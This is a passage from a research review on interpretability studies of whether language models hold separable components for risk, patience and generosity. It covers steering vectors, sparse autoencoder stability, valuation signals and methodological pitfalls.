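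Zhang and colleagues cite Burks and colleagues (2009), who tested about 1,000 trainee truck drivers and found that those with better cognitive skills were both more patient and more willing to take calculated risks. Zhang and colleagues also cite Dohmen and colleagues (2011), who found in a large German survey that willingness to take risks varied with sex, age, height and parents' education.

The survey and the truck driver results both suggest the opposite of the human pattern that Leng and Nguyen describe. If risk-takers tend to be more patient, the steered models resemble people in this respect. But the human evidence isn't settled, partly because utility curvature distorts it too. Risk-averse people can look impatient for the same reason as the chooser with square-root utility.

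Even a firm correlation between human preferences would be the wrong thing to compare with a steering result, because a survey compares people who differ in many ways, whereas steering changes one thing inside one model. Suppose that education makes people both more patient and bolder, and that neither trait affects the other. Patience and boldness will then be correlated across the population, but persuading someone to take more risks won't make them more patient. Boldness might also increase patience within each person even if the two are uncorrelated in the survey, for instance because young people are bolder but less patient for other reasons.

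Experiments that change something within people are the human counterpart of steering. Zhang and colleagues cite one by Sáez and colleagues (2015), in which a drug that prolongs dopamine's effects led people to divide money more equally. If the same volunteers had also answered questions about gambles and delayed payments, the results could be compared with a row of the grid for a language model.

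Surveys can test whether preferences correlate across people. The equivalent for AI would be to test whether they correlate across many models, or across many roles given to one model. Correlations across roles would mostly reflect what the model has learned about kinds of people. For example, when Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the role of a heroin user, its discount rate rose from 0.0016 to 0.0025 a day. The same role might well change its choices between gambles, but a correlation between the two shifts could come entirely from how texts portray heroin users.

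A steering vector built from contrasting prompts can pick up such portrayals. For example, a prompt that asks for risk-seeking answers might suggest a reckless gambler. But Leng and Nguyen's vector made the models more patient, which counts against the gambler explanation because the stereotypical gambler is impatient. Their prompts might instead have suggested a long-term investor, who accepts risk and is willing to wait.

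### Side effects of personality steering

*PERSONA* describes ten vectors for steering a model's personality, one for each end of the five dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Some vectors from different dimensions point in partly similar directions, such as those for "nervous" and "careless", which the paper attributes to texts that link anxiety with poor attention. According to the paper, such overlaps cause predictable side effects but don't prevent researchers from combining vectors.

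One of its experiments suggests a way to test how closely two preferences are linked. Adding the vector for "outgoing" while subtracting the one for "compassionate" kept the model highly extraverted but made it less agreeable. Researchers could similarly add a risk vector and subtract enough of a patience vector to hold the corrected discount rate constant. If the model still took more gambles, that would show that its risk attitude can change without its patience changing.

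The same paper also gives a reason to be cautious about small side effects on giving. A language model scored how strongly the steered answers expressed each trait, from 0 to 100. The "nervous" vector raised the nervousness score from 13 to 97, but the "self-interested" vector raised the self-interest score only from 8 to 21, even at the highest strength tested. *PERSONA* attributes this resistance to safety training.

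If a vector designed to make a model more selfish barely does so, we should expect a risk vector to have little effect on the model's selfishness too, whether or not the two preferences share a component. The weak effect in Leng and Nguyen's dictator games would be more informative if they compared it with the effect of a selfishness vector in the same models. Some models can become more selfish. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's offers fell by half when Zhang and colleagues assigned it a selfish role.

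Two economic preferences could also change together because both depend on a personality trait. According to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, interventions on the five personality dimensions, particularly openness to experience, changed several models' willingness to take risks. If openness also made a model more patient, adding a risk vector that partly represented openness would lower the model's discount rate. To detect this, researchers would need to measure openness alongside the economic choices and check whether risk and patience are still linked when they hold openness constant.

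## Are several named traits one shared disposition?

If one broader trait underlies both risk-taking and patience, naming them separately overstates how many parts a model has. Yap reports a possible example among traits that matter for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Five vectors, each named for a different trait, all mainly changed whether the model acted on its own or asked the user. The measurements are too crude to show that the model has only one such trait, but they do show that the vectors did not control five separate traits.

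Preferences could also be distinct and still feed into a shared signal for how good an option is. Researchers have found several candidates for such a signal, though their tests didn't cover gambles, delayed payments and sharing.

### Five vectors with one main effect

Yap studied autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight Alibaba model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. For each of these five traits, Yap trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features to distinguish prompts meant to bring the trait out from prompts meant to suppress it. Yap then made the steering vector by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its weight in the probe.

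The model then worked on 50 tasks in areas such as coding and research. It could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user questions. Yap ran every task once without steering and once in each of 35 steered conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs, and computed five scores from the record of tool calls. The table shows how much each vector changed each score at a steering strength of 2, measured in standard deviations. Each vector's effect on its own trait is in bold.

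| Score | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk-calibration vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: never asks the user | **0.94** | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use: number of other tool calls | 1.00 | **0.62** | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence: number of turns | 0.37 | 0.08 | **−0.52** | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk: share of calls that run code or write files | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | **0.40** | 0.65 |
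| Deference: asks at least once | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | **−0.52** |

None of the five vectors has its largest effect on the score for its own trait. The persistence and deference vectors reduced the traits they are named after, and all five made the model ask the user less often. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly act on one "agency axis", the disposition to act independently or defer to the user.

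This axis doesn't correspond to a single direction in the activations. The largest cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was 0.086, but most of the vectors act at different layers, so their angles are hard to compare. Yap interprets this as several distinct pushes leading to the same behaviour.

The model may also decide whether to ask while it is still reading the prompt. Adding the autonomy vector only while the model read the prompt increased its other tool calls, but adding it only while the model wrote had no detectable effect.

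### What the scores can support

The autonomy and deference vectors couldn't have passed the specificity test, because their scores are exact opposites. The tool-use vector could have passed but narrowly failed, with 0.62 on the tool-use score and 0.68 on the autonomy score. With 50 tasks per condition, that difference could easily be noise.

The largest effects in the table are also the most misleading, because a run in which the model does nothing counts as autonomous. The values in the autonomy row fit an unsteered model that asked in 23 of the 50 tasks, in which case an effect of 1.29 means that the steered model never asked. But Yap also reports that 70 percent of runs with the risk-calibration vector contained no tool calls, compared with 38 percent without steering. Most of the steered runs that counted as autonomous were therefore runs in which the model took no action.

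The risk score has a similar problem. If a model asks the user three times and runs code once, its score is 25 percent. If it stops asking and still runs code once, its score is 100 percent, although it has taken no additional risk.

Asking also made up 78 percent of the unsteered model's tool calls. Any steering strong enough to disrupt this behaviour would therefore raise the autonomy score. Yap reports no results for random vectors of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the shared effect comes from disturbing the model.

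But disturbance can't easily explain the autonomy vector's effect. At a strength of 2, the model asked the user 0.12 questions per task, down from 1.04, and made 2.10 other tool calls, up from 0.30. Nearly half of all its calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. This effect remains significant after correction for the 35 comparisons.

The vectors also led to different kinds of action, which the five scores mostly don't measure. With the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88 percent of the model's calls were web searches. With the autonomy vector, the model divided its calls almost evenly between searching and running code. The model could therefore have a shared tendency to act alongside more specific tendencies that determine how it acts.

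### The risk-calibration vector

Yap's clearest result comes from comparing risk calibration with tool use. The two probes used the same sparse autoencoder at the same layer, but their weights were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.017. They predicted their labels almost equally well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.795 for risk calibration and 0.792 for tool use, and the vectors had similar lengths. Yet the tool-use vector, at its highest strength, raised the number of tool calls other than questions from 0.30 to 4.00 per task. The risk-calibration vector made the model ask fewer questions but did not lead it to take other actions instead.

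Layer choice and probe quality were nearly the same for the two vectors, so they can't explain the difference. Yap puts the risk-calibration vector's best effect on other tool calls at 0.00, but the table above gives 0.26 for what appears to be the same count. That effect isn't significant, and the tool-use vector's effect was more than twice as large at the same strength. Yap also calls the risk-calibration direction "causally inert", which is an overstatement because the vector stops the model from asking questions. It failed to redirect behaviour, which is one example of the wider gap between predicting a behaviour and controlling it.

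The result provides little evidence about risk attitude in the economist's sense. Yap's prompts for risk calibration varied how novel an approach the model took, how far it widened the task and how much uncertainty it tolerated. The score counts code and file changes, but running code to add up a column of figures involves little risk. The score also doesn't measure whether the model gives up expected value to avoid uncertainty. The failure therefore doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' use of a direction to change bets.

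For this one model, Yap's study supports the conclusions that the autonomy vector changes how the model acts, that none of the five vectors controls only its own trait, and that a vector can predict its labels well without redirecting behaviour. It doesn't establish that the five traits are one thing inside the model, which would take better scores, random controls and tests on other models. The study also has a single author, and other researchers would need to repeat it.

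### A signal for the preferred option

Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain converts different rewards into a common currency so that it can compare food with money, for example. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in language models. They reasoned that intervening on the pathway a model uses for one judgement should also change its other judgements if they share that pathway, but not if they use separate ones.

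Lu and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-14B as it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and found the axis along which the activations varied most. Steering along this axis also changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, and whether it accepted factual claims. The effects on value judgements and headlines appeared in all eight models tested, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lu and colleagues suggest that the directions other researchers have found for risk preference and similar traits may share this axis.

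However, these tasks all involved some form of approval, such as support, a positive rating or the answer "right", so the direction may represent a readiness to approve or agree. A choice between $45 and a coin flip doesn't involve agreement, so the direction might have no effect on it. In a related test, the direction had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

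Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from choices instead. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and let the model pick one to do. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a probe to predict that utility from the model's activations at the end of the task's text. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

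In Gemma, the probe's direction also controlled the choice. Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations for the text of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Going from a strong push against a task to an equally strong push for it raised the model's chance of choosing that task from about 1 to 99 percent. The strongest push was only 6 percent of the typical length of an activation, and random directions had no effect. Steering the tasks separately matters because adding the same value to both would leave the choice unchanged.

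They then gave the models personas with very different tastes, including a character who enjoys cruelty. That character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the character's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, and steering with it changed the choices of all six personas tested. The model seems to partly reuse the same direction to represent the preferences of whichever persona it adopts.

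In an abstract on the website of MATS, a research training programme, Gilg and colleagues call the representation "largely shared across personas". In the full text, they claim only that some preference information transfers, which fits the results better. When they applied a probe trained on one persona to another, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was applied to. Almost nothing transferred in either direction between the default assistant and a version of Qwen that they had fine-tuned to be sadistic.

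Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98 to 99 percent of choices unchanged, so the direction apparently isn't necessary for the choice either. In Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better, but steering barely changed choices. The direction is therefore a good candidate for a general preference signal only in Gemma.

### Described pain and pleasure

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) investigated whether descriptions of pain and pleasure affect a model's choice through an identifiable signal. The study used Gemma-2-9B-it, the same model in which Zhu and colleagues steered choices between gambles. The model had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In some prompts, picking 3 also brought pain, and in others, picking 2 brought pleasure.

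When no choice brought pain or pleasure, the model always picked 3. It almost never picked 3 when that choice brought pain, even pain rated 1 out of 10. When 2 brought pleasure rated from 1 to 10, the model picked 2 in 98 percent of cases. When the prompt described the pleasure in words instead, the model picked 3 in 99 percent of cases, even though the descriptions went up to "exhilarating". These choices depend more on the format than on the amount of pleasure or pain, so they are weak evidence that the model weighs either against points.

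Bianco and Shiller fitted probes that distinguished pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting at the first layers, and predicted the stated intensity fairly well. But they tested the probes on the same prompts they had used to fit them, and a probe could separate the two kinds of prompt just by detecting the words "pain" and "pleasure".

Steering had modest effects. Bianco and Shiller took the mean difference between pleasure and pain prompts and added this direction at layer 15. The strongest steering one way raised the probability of "2" relative to "3" from 78 to 90 percent, and equally strong steering the other way lowered it to 42 percent. At layer 13 the effect reversed. Removing the direction at layer 15 barely changed the choice. They examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so a stronger signal could appear later.

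The design also makes a general valuation signal hard to find. Pain attached to 3 makes 2 more attractive, and so does pleasure attached to 2. A signal for how much better 2 is than 3 would rise in both sets of prompts, so subtracting one set's average from the other's would largely cancel it. The remainder may mostly be the difference between the concepts of pain and pleasure. Attaching pain to 2 in half the prompts and to 3 in the other half would avoid this problem.

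A model can also represent something as bad without using that representation to choose. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews claims that models have internal states that work like pleasure or displeasure, whether or not the models feel anything. Williams argues that current experiments don't adequately distinguish such states from preferences, role-play or judgements about value. In one study he discusses, Han and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to find rewards in a text maze. The direction that distinguished rewards from penalties also tracked whether the model answered unrelated questions correctly. This direction could be a general record of how well the model is doing, rather than a comparison of options before it chooses.

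### Separate inputs to one valuation

A common valuation signal could coexist with separate components for risk, time and social preferences. Each component would adjust an option's value for one consideration, and a later part of the model would combine the adjustments. For example:

V = own payoff − penalty for uncertainty − penalty for delay + θ × other's payoff

If an option is a gamble, the own payoff is its expected value. The model would compute V for each option and choose the one with the higher V.

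Suppose a coin flip for $100 carries a $10 penalty, a year's delay carries a $25 penalty, and θ is 0.5. The flip is worth $40, less than a sure $45. A payment of $100 in a year is worth $75, less than $80 now. An even split of $100 is worth $50 + 0.5 × $50 = $75, less than $80 for oneself and nothing for the other person. The table shows how much better or worse different interventions make the first option in each pair.

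| Intervention | Coin flip vs $45 | $100 in a year vs $80 now | Even split vs $80 for oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |
| Uncertainty penalty cut to $2 | **+$3** | −$5 | −$5 |
| Delay penalty cut to $17 | −$5 | **+$3** | −$5 |
| θ raised to 0.66 | −$5 | −$5 | **+$3** |
| $8 added to V for the first option | **+$3** | **+$3** | **+$3** |

The middle three interventions each change one kind of choice, so their components are separable, but the last changes all three kinds. A researcher who found only the signal for V might conclude that risk, time and social preferences are a single disposition, while one who found only the inputs might conclude that they are unrelated. Changing V should also have changed giving, so the link between risk and time that Leng and Nguyen report would need a vector that affects two inputs.

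Yap's vectors could be related in a similar way, with several distinct inputs affecting one decision about whether to ask or act. The five traits would share that decision, but it would not be a general measure of value.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) examines a related case, comparing how models express a value unprompted with how they express it when told to. For the same value, the directions for the two kinds of expression partly overlapped, and some of the relevant neurons were common to both while others were specific to one.

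Other evidence counts against a single signal for everything a model evaluates. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* found that ten models' reported feelings about money tended to exaggerate gains, but most models' choices did not. Reported feelings and choices therefore probably don't come from the same valuation in a simple way, though different kinds of choice might still share one.

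### An experiment that could show it

Researchers could first find a valuation signal in choices that involve no uncertainty, delay or other person, as Gilg and colleagues did with tasks. The researchers could then measure that signal for the options in the table. If the model treats the coin flip and a sure $40 as equally good, the signal should be the same for both, and for any delayed payment or split that the model values at $40.

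The next step would be to check whether the separate preferences affect choices through this signal. Suppose a risk vector raises the share of coin flips taken from 30 to 60 percent. Researchers would apply the vector again while holding the valuation reading for each option at its unsteered value, using the kind of clamping Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used for cooperation. If the share fell to 33 percent, about nine tenths of the vector's effect would depend on the valuation signal. If it stayed at 60 percent, the effect would not depend on that signal. Bianco and Shiller propose a related method, path patching, to trace how information about pain and pleasure reaches the decision. Researchers would need to repeat the test with the vectors for patience and giving.

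A more demanding test would copy readings from one category into another. In the example, copying the reading for $100 in a year into the coin flip should raise the flip's value from $40 to $75, so the model should choose the flip over $45. Copying in the reading for a split worth $40 should leave the flip's value at $40. Both results together would be hard to explain unless the model used one scale for all three categories.

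The researchers would also need to rule out a signal that represents only which answer to give. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders. Copying the activation at the marker that ends the user's turn from one run into the other reversed the choice in 57 percent of cases. In a smaller set of prompts, copying reversed the choice in 84 percent of cases, and still did so in 31 percent when both tasks were replaced with unrelated ones. The activation therefore carried some information about which position to choose, regardless of which task was there. Every two-option question could share such a signal, even if the model valued money, delays and other people in unrelated ways.

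Reading the signal on the text of the first option avoids this problem. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations there can't reflect a comparison with the second option.

Redundancy is a harder problem. Removing Gilg and colleagues' direction barely changed Gemma's choices, so the model may also represent the same valuation along other directions. Clamping one direction could then leave the risk vector's effect intact even if a shared valuation existed. Researchers would have to hold the other directions fixed too before concluding that there is no shared valuation.

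## Could the components be products of the method?

A researcher can find a component that changes a model's choices even though the model doesn't normally use it to make them. This can happen because the prompts supplied the category, the model represents a fact without acting on it, the result depends on the choice of method, or a sparse autoencoder learned its features partly by chance. Each problem can be partly addressed, usually with another experiment.

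### Components for an assigned role

Zhang and colleagues looked for altruism by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to be a "generous" dictator with its activations when it was prompted to be a "selfish" one. Subtracting one set from the other should remove most of any general tendency to follow the prompt, because that tendency should be about equally active in both cases. But the subtraction does not remove the model's representation of which word the prompt contained. Later layers could use that representation just as they would use a representation of "cautious" or "sarcastic". The features would then belong to a mechanism for playing assigned roles, and the model might not use them when it divides money without a role.

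Patching between the two prompts can't rule this out, because copying the record of "selfish" into the generous run should lower the offer whether the record belongs to a role-playing mechanism or to the model's own altruism.

The best way to answer this objection is to test the component in new games and on prompts that assign no role. Zhang and colleagues' vector changed offers even when the prompt assigned no role, and Sun and Zhang's vector, built from moral dilemmas, increased giving in the dictator game. These results show that the vectors don't depend on one prompt. But adding a vector for "selfish" to a neutral prompt may have much the same effect as writing the word "selfish" into the prompt, and it is already known that models can act selfishly when asked.

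Removing the component from the activations on a neutral prompt is more informative, because if the model's usual offer depends on the component, removing it should change that offer. Subtracting the vector is a different test, because it can push the activations toward the selfish role even if the component contributed nothing before.

Researchers could also repeat the search with other role words. If the same attention steps carry "generous" in the dictator game and "cautious" in a choice between gambles, those steps probably handle roles in general. Parts that respond only to "generous" would be better candidates for an altruism component. Researchers could instead drop the role words and compare activations by what the model chose, as Lee and colleagues did for bets.

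Transfer to new tasks often fails, so it is a serious test. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built 36 vectors for writing styles in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the models from the two altruism studies. To build the vectors, they told each model to use or avoid a style while answering general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then added the vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails.

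Many of the vectors had weaker effects on the new tasks, especially summaries. The vectors for headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while the one for tweet style had a stronger effect than before. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the vectors may capture aspects of a style that depend on the task. Part of the drop may come from how they ran the tests, since they used different judges and scales for the two settings and had tuned the layers and strengths on the original questions. Styles aren't economic preferences, but a vector that works in a dictator game could fail in the same way when a model advises someone on donating to charity.

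### Facts that models read but don't use

A model can also represent a risk clearly without using it in a recommendation. In *Reading Is Not Using*, researchers condensed the annual reports of twelve US companies and inserted a paragraph about a risk into each, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They compared the model's probability of recommending a sale with its average probability across five versions with a neutral paragraph in the same place.

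In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open-weight Alibaba model, the risk raised the probability of "sell" by 3.2 percentage points when the document was 2,000 tokens long. When unrelated text lengthened the document to 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the risk had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph, but the model still answered direct questions about the risk correctly for all twelve companies.

In 2,000-token documents, the 24 sparse autoencoder features that best distinguished sentences about risk from other sentences were about 60 times as active on the risk paragraph as on the neutral ones. In the longest documents, they were still about 30 times as active. But at the last token before the recommendation, their activity was the same with and without the risk paragraph, regardless of document length.

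This was true even at 2,000 tokens, where the risk did affect the recommendation. The model was therefore using the information, but these features did not reflect it at the decision token. The features also did not seem to carry the information from the paragraph. Removing an eight-dimensional subspace built from them at every token of the paragraph changed the recommendation no more than removing a random subspace did.

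The paragraph's influence came through two other routes. Blocking every attention head's access to the paragraph removed 44 to 48 percent of its effect. Some layers of this model also keep a fixed-size running summary, called a recurrent state. Replacing that summary with one from a neutral document removed about 65 percent of the effect, and putting the risky document's summary into a neutral document recreated about 44 percent. These shares don't have to add up to 100 because the two routes feed into each other. Swapping summaries between two neutral documents also changed the result somewhat, but in no consistent direction.

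The 24 features concern the topic of risk, not the model's attitude to it, and the same experiment shows how a researcher could easily misread that attitude. The researchers wrote seven versions of each risk, from nearly harmless to nearly ruinous. The probability of "sell" varied across these versions by 23 percentage points in short documents but by only 4 in the longest. The model still ranked pairs of versions correctly 79 percent of the time in the longest documents, down from 93 percent. An economist who saw only the recommendations might conclude that the model had become more tolerant of risk, when less of the information about the risk was affecting its decision.

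To show that a model uses a component, researchers need to remove it from ordinary runs and check whether the model's choices change, as Lee and colleagues did with their betting direction. Probe accuracy can't replace this test, because the layers where probes read time preference best were not the layers where steering it worked best.

### Different methods, different results

*SteeringSafety* compares five steering methods in three open-weight models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. One method, CAA, adds the mean difference in activations between answers to multiple-choice questions. Another, PCA, adds the direction along which the activations for contrasting prompts vary most. Both made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to invent facts, but PCA also made it more faithful to a text it had been given, while CAA made it less faithful. A researcher using only PCA might have concluded that the two kinds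 of error share a mechanism, while a researcher using only CAA might have concluded that reducing one kind increases the other.

The methods also rank differently from model to model, as the table shows for steering against social bias. Each figure is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, divided by the typical size of its side effects. A negative figure means the bias got worse.

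| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM: removes the mean difference throughout the model | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| ACE: resets the reading along the mean difference to a baseline | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA: adds a mean difference at one layer | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| PCA: adds the main direction of variation at one layer | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
| LAT: adds directions of variation at several layers | **7.05** | 1.42 | **8.37** |

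LAT has the highest ratio in two of the models and the lowest in the third. Every method achieved less than 20 percent of the possible improvement, so some of the high ratios mostly reflect small side effects. The methods differ in their prompts, directions and points of intervention, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The paper makes no claim about the cause, but suggests that models may pack many concepts into the same dimensions, so that each method picks up a different mixture of them.

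*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested whether the distance between the two sets of examples predicts how well a vector steers, which would let researchers recognise a good vector without testing it. Across 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, including vegan advocacy, extraversion and manipulation, the correlation between separation and steering success was −0.045, so separation explained about 0.2 percent of the variation.

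That figure warrants caution because the paper describes separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. It also measures success by how strongly the steered answers express the trait, without subtracting how strongly the model expresses it without steering. All the vectors came from one layer. But a second result supports the same conclusion. As Bas and Novak used more examples, the two sets of activations moved closer together while steering improved. A large gap between "generous" and "selfish" activations is therefore weak evidence that the vector between them controls generosity.

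The best way to test whether the components are products of the method is to compare the side effects of vectors built with several methods. Researchers should also vary the prompts, because two methods applied to the same flawed prompts can agree because of the flaw. The link between risk and patience that Leng and Nguyen report is based on one kind of probe, so it hasn't yet been tested this way.

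### Features that change from run to run

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, determined by a setting called the seed. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can learn different features. In an experiment by Paulo and Belrose (2025) on Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the features appeared in both autoencoders.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this problem is partly avoidable. They pair the features of the two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, ignoring signs. An average of 1 would mean that the dictionaries contain the same directions. Top-k autoencoders reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M, a small research model. Matched features with similar directions usually had similar meanings, according to a language model that compared their descriptions.

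The average similarity between features and their matches was 0.964 for the most frequently active features but only 0.514 for the rarest. This gap matters for economic preferences if the relevant features are rarely active in ordinary text, as a feature for refusing unfair offers might be.

Training settings also have a large effect on feature stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with three seeds on the even smaller Pythia-70m. They counted a feature as stable if each of the other two autoencoders had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The share of stable features was 64 percent when the autoencoder kept 64 features active at a time, 56 percent with 128 and 3 percent with 256.

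An autoencoder can rebuild activations well and still have unreliable features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were nearly as good, but only 2 percent of the features had a close match in the 500-million-token autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29 percent did.

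The size of the dictionary is another arbitrary choice. A single feature for generosity in a small dictionary might become separate features for giving money and giving time in a larger one, so neither dictionary may contain the canonical features many researchers hope to find, meaning a unique and complete set that can't be divided further. Song and colleagues tested the effect of size on artificial data built from 80 known features. Dictionaries with 160 entries matched the known features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but matched each other less well, at 0.77, because the spare entries could hold different near-copies of the same feature in each run. When the data contained 800 features and the dictionary had room for only 80, the two averages fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, so researchers can't choose the correct size in advance.

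Even features with an obvious meaning can play different causal roles in different autoencoders. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to just one word. Removing such a feature usually made the model less likely to produce that word. But with LlamaScope, a published family of autoencoders, the word returned to within a factor of two of its previous rank among possible next words 96 to 98 percent of the time. Cho and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of autoencoder as an experimental variable.

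Simpler methods can be just as good for reading information from activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. Adding the feature-based probes to a researcher's set of methods gave no consistent improvement. They also often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language. These results don't concern steering, but they suggest comparing steering by a set of altruism features with steering by a plain mean difference. If the mean difference controls giving just as well, the features may help to describe the mechanism without being its natural parts.

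### Why a subspace may be a better candidate

A subspace can be divided into features in many ways. Suppose a model represents everything relevant to generosity in a plane, and the difference between a generous and a selfish run is (3, 4). One dictionary has the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activities of 3 and 4. Another has (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), with activities of about 4.95 and 0.71. Both dictionaries rebuild (3, 4) exactly.

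A researcher with the first dictionary would find two features of similar importance. With the second, she would find one dominant feature and could easily overlook the other. Removing the most active feature would leave 3 units of the difference with the first dictionary and 0.71 with the second. Removing the whole plane would leave none of the difference, whichever dictionary she used.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found some support for this idea in real models. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the features that changed between seeds were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared from run to run. These features also contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, so many of them may not matter much for behaviour.

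Some individual features do seem to be reproducible, so not every feature is an arbitrary slice of a stable subspace. Lim and colleagues checked whether their stable features matched only because some similar direction was bound to be nearby. The matched features were active on largely the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations close to zero.

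For altruism, researchers could train several dictionaries, repeat the search in each and find the subspace the selected features share. They would then patch that whole subspace. Zhang and colleagues' results for hundreds of features together should depend less on the dictionary than their labels for individual features do. Researchers would also need to patch a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as a control, because a large enough subspace will contain part of almost anything. Using a subspace can still fail, as it did in the attempt to remove the risk paragraph's influence.

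### Interpreting a failure to separate preferences

The same problems can hide a real separation between two preferences. Flawed prompts can mix two components that are separate in the model, and a vector may have no effect because it is at the wrong layer or points in a slightly wrong direction. Yap's failed risk-calibration vector is therefore only weak evidence about whether that model has a separate component for risk.

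Redundancy can also produce a false negative. In *Reading Is Not Using*, blocking the few attention heads that focused most on the risk paragraph left the recommendation unchanged, but blocking all the heads removed nearly half of the effect. From the first result alone, researchers might have concluded that attention didn't carry the information.

Some effects are too small for the measurement to detect. The same researchers found that the model's standard number format rounded its logits to steps of about 0.125, which was larger than several of the effects they were looking for. A change of that size moves the probability of choosing an option only from 50 to 53 percent. They recalculated the logits with greater precision before interpreting any negative result. Studies that count sampled answers have a similar limit. With 200 choices in each of two conditions, a difference of less than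 about 10 percentage points could easily be chance.

A negative result is more convincing when the same test has detected an effect that is known to exist. The finding that the risk did not influence the model in long documents is credible partly because the same measurement detected the risk's influence in short ones.

To test their search method, researchers could train two small add-ons into one model, as Wang and colleagues did for risk. One add-on would change only choices between gambles, and the other only choices about delayed payments. After confirming this, the researchers would apply the method to the modified model without using what they know about the add-ons. If the method reported a single shared component, its failure to separate risk from patience in an ordinary model would be very weak evidence that the two share a component. If it found both add-ons but repeatedly failed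 to separate the ordinary preferences, a shared component would become more plausible, although trained add-ons may be easier to find than whatever the model learned by itself.
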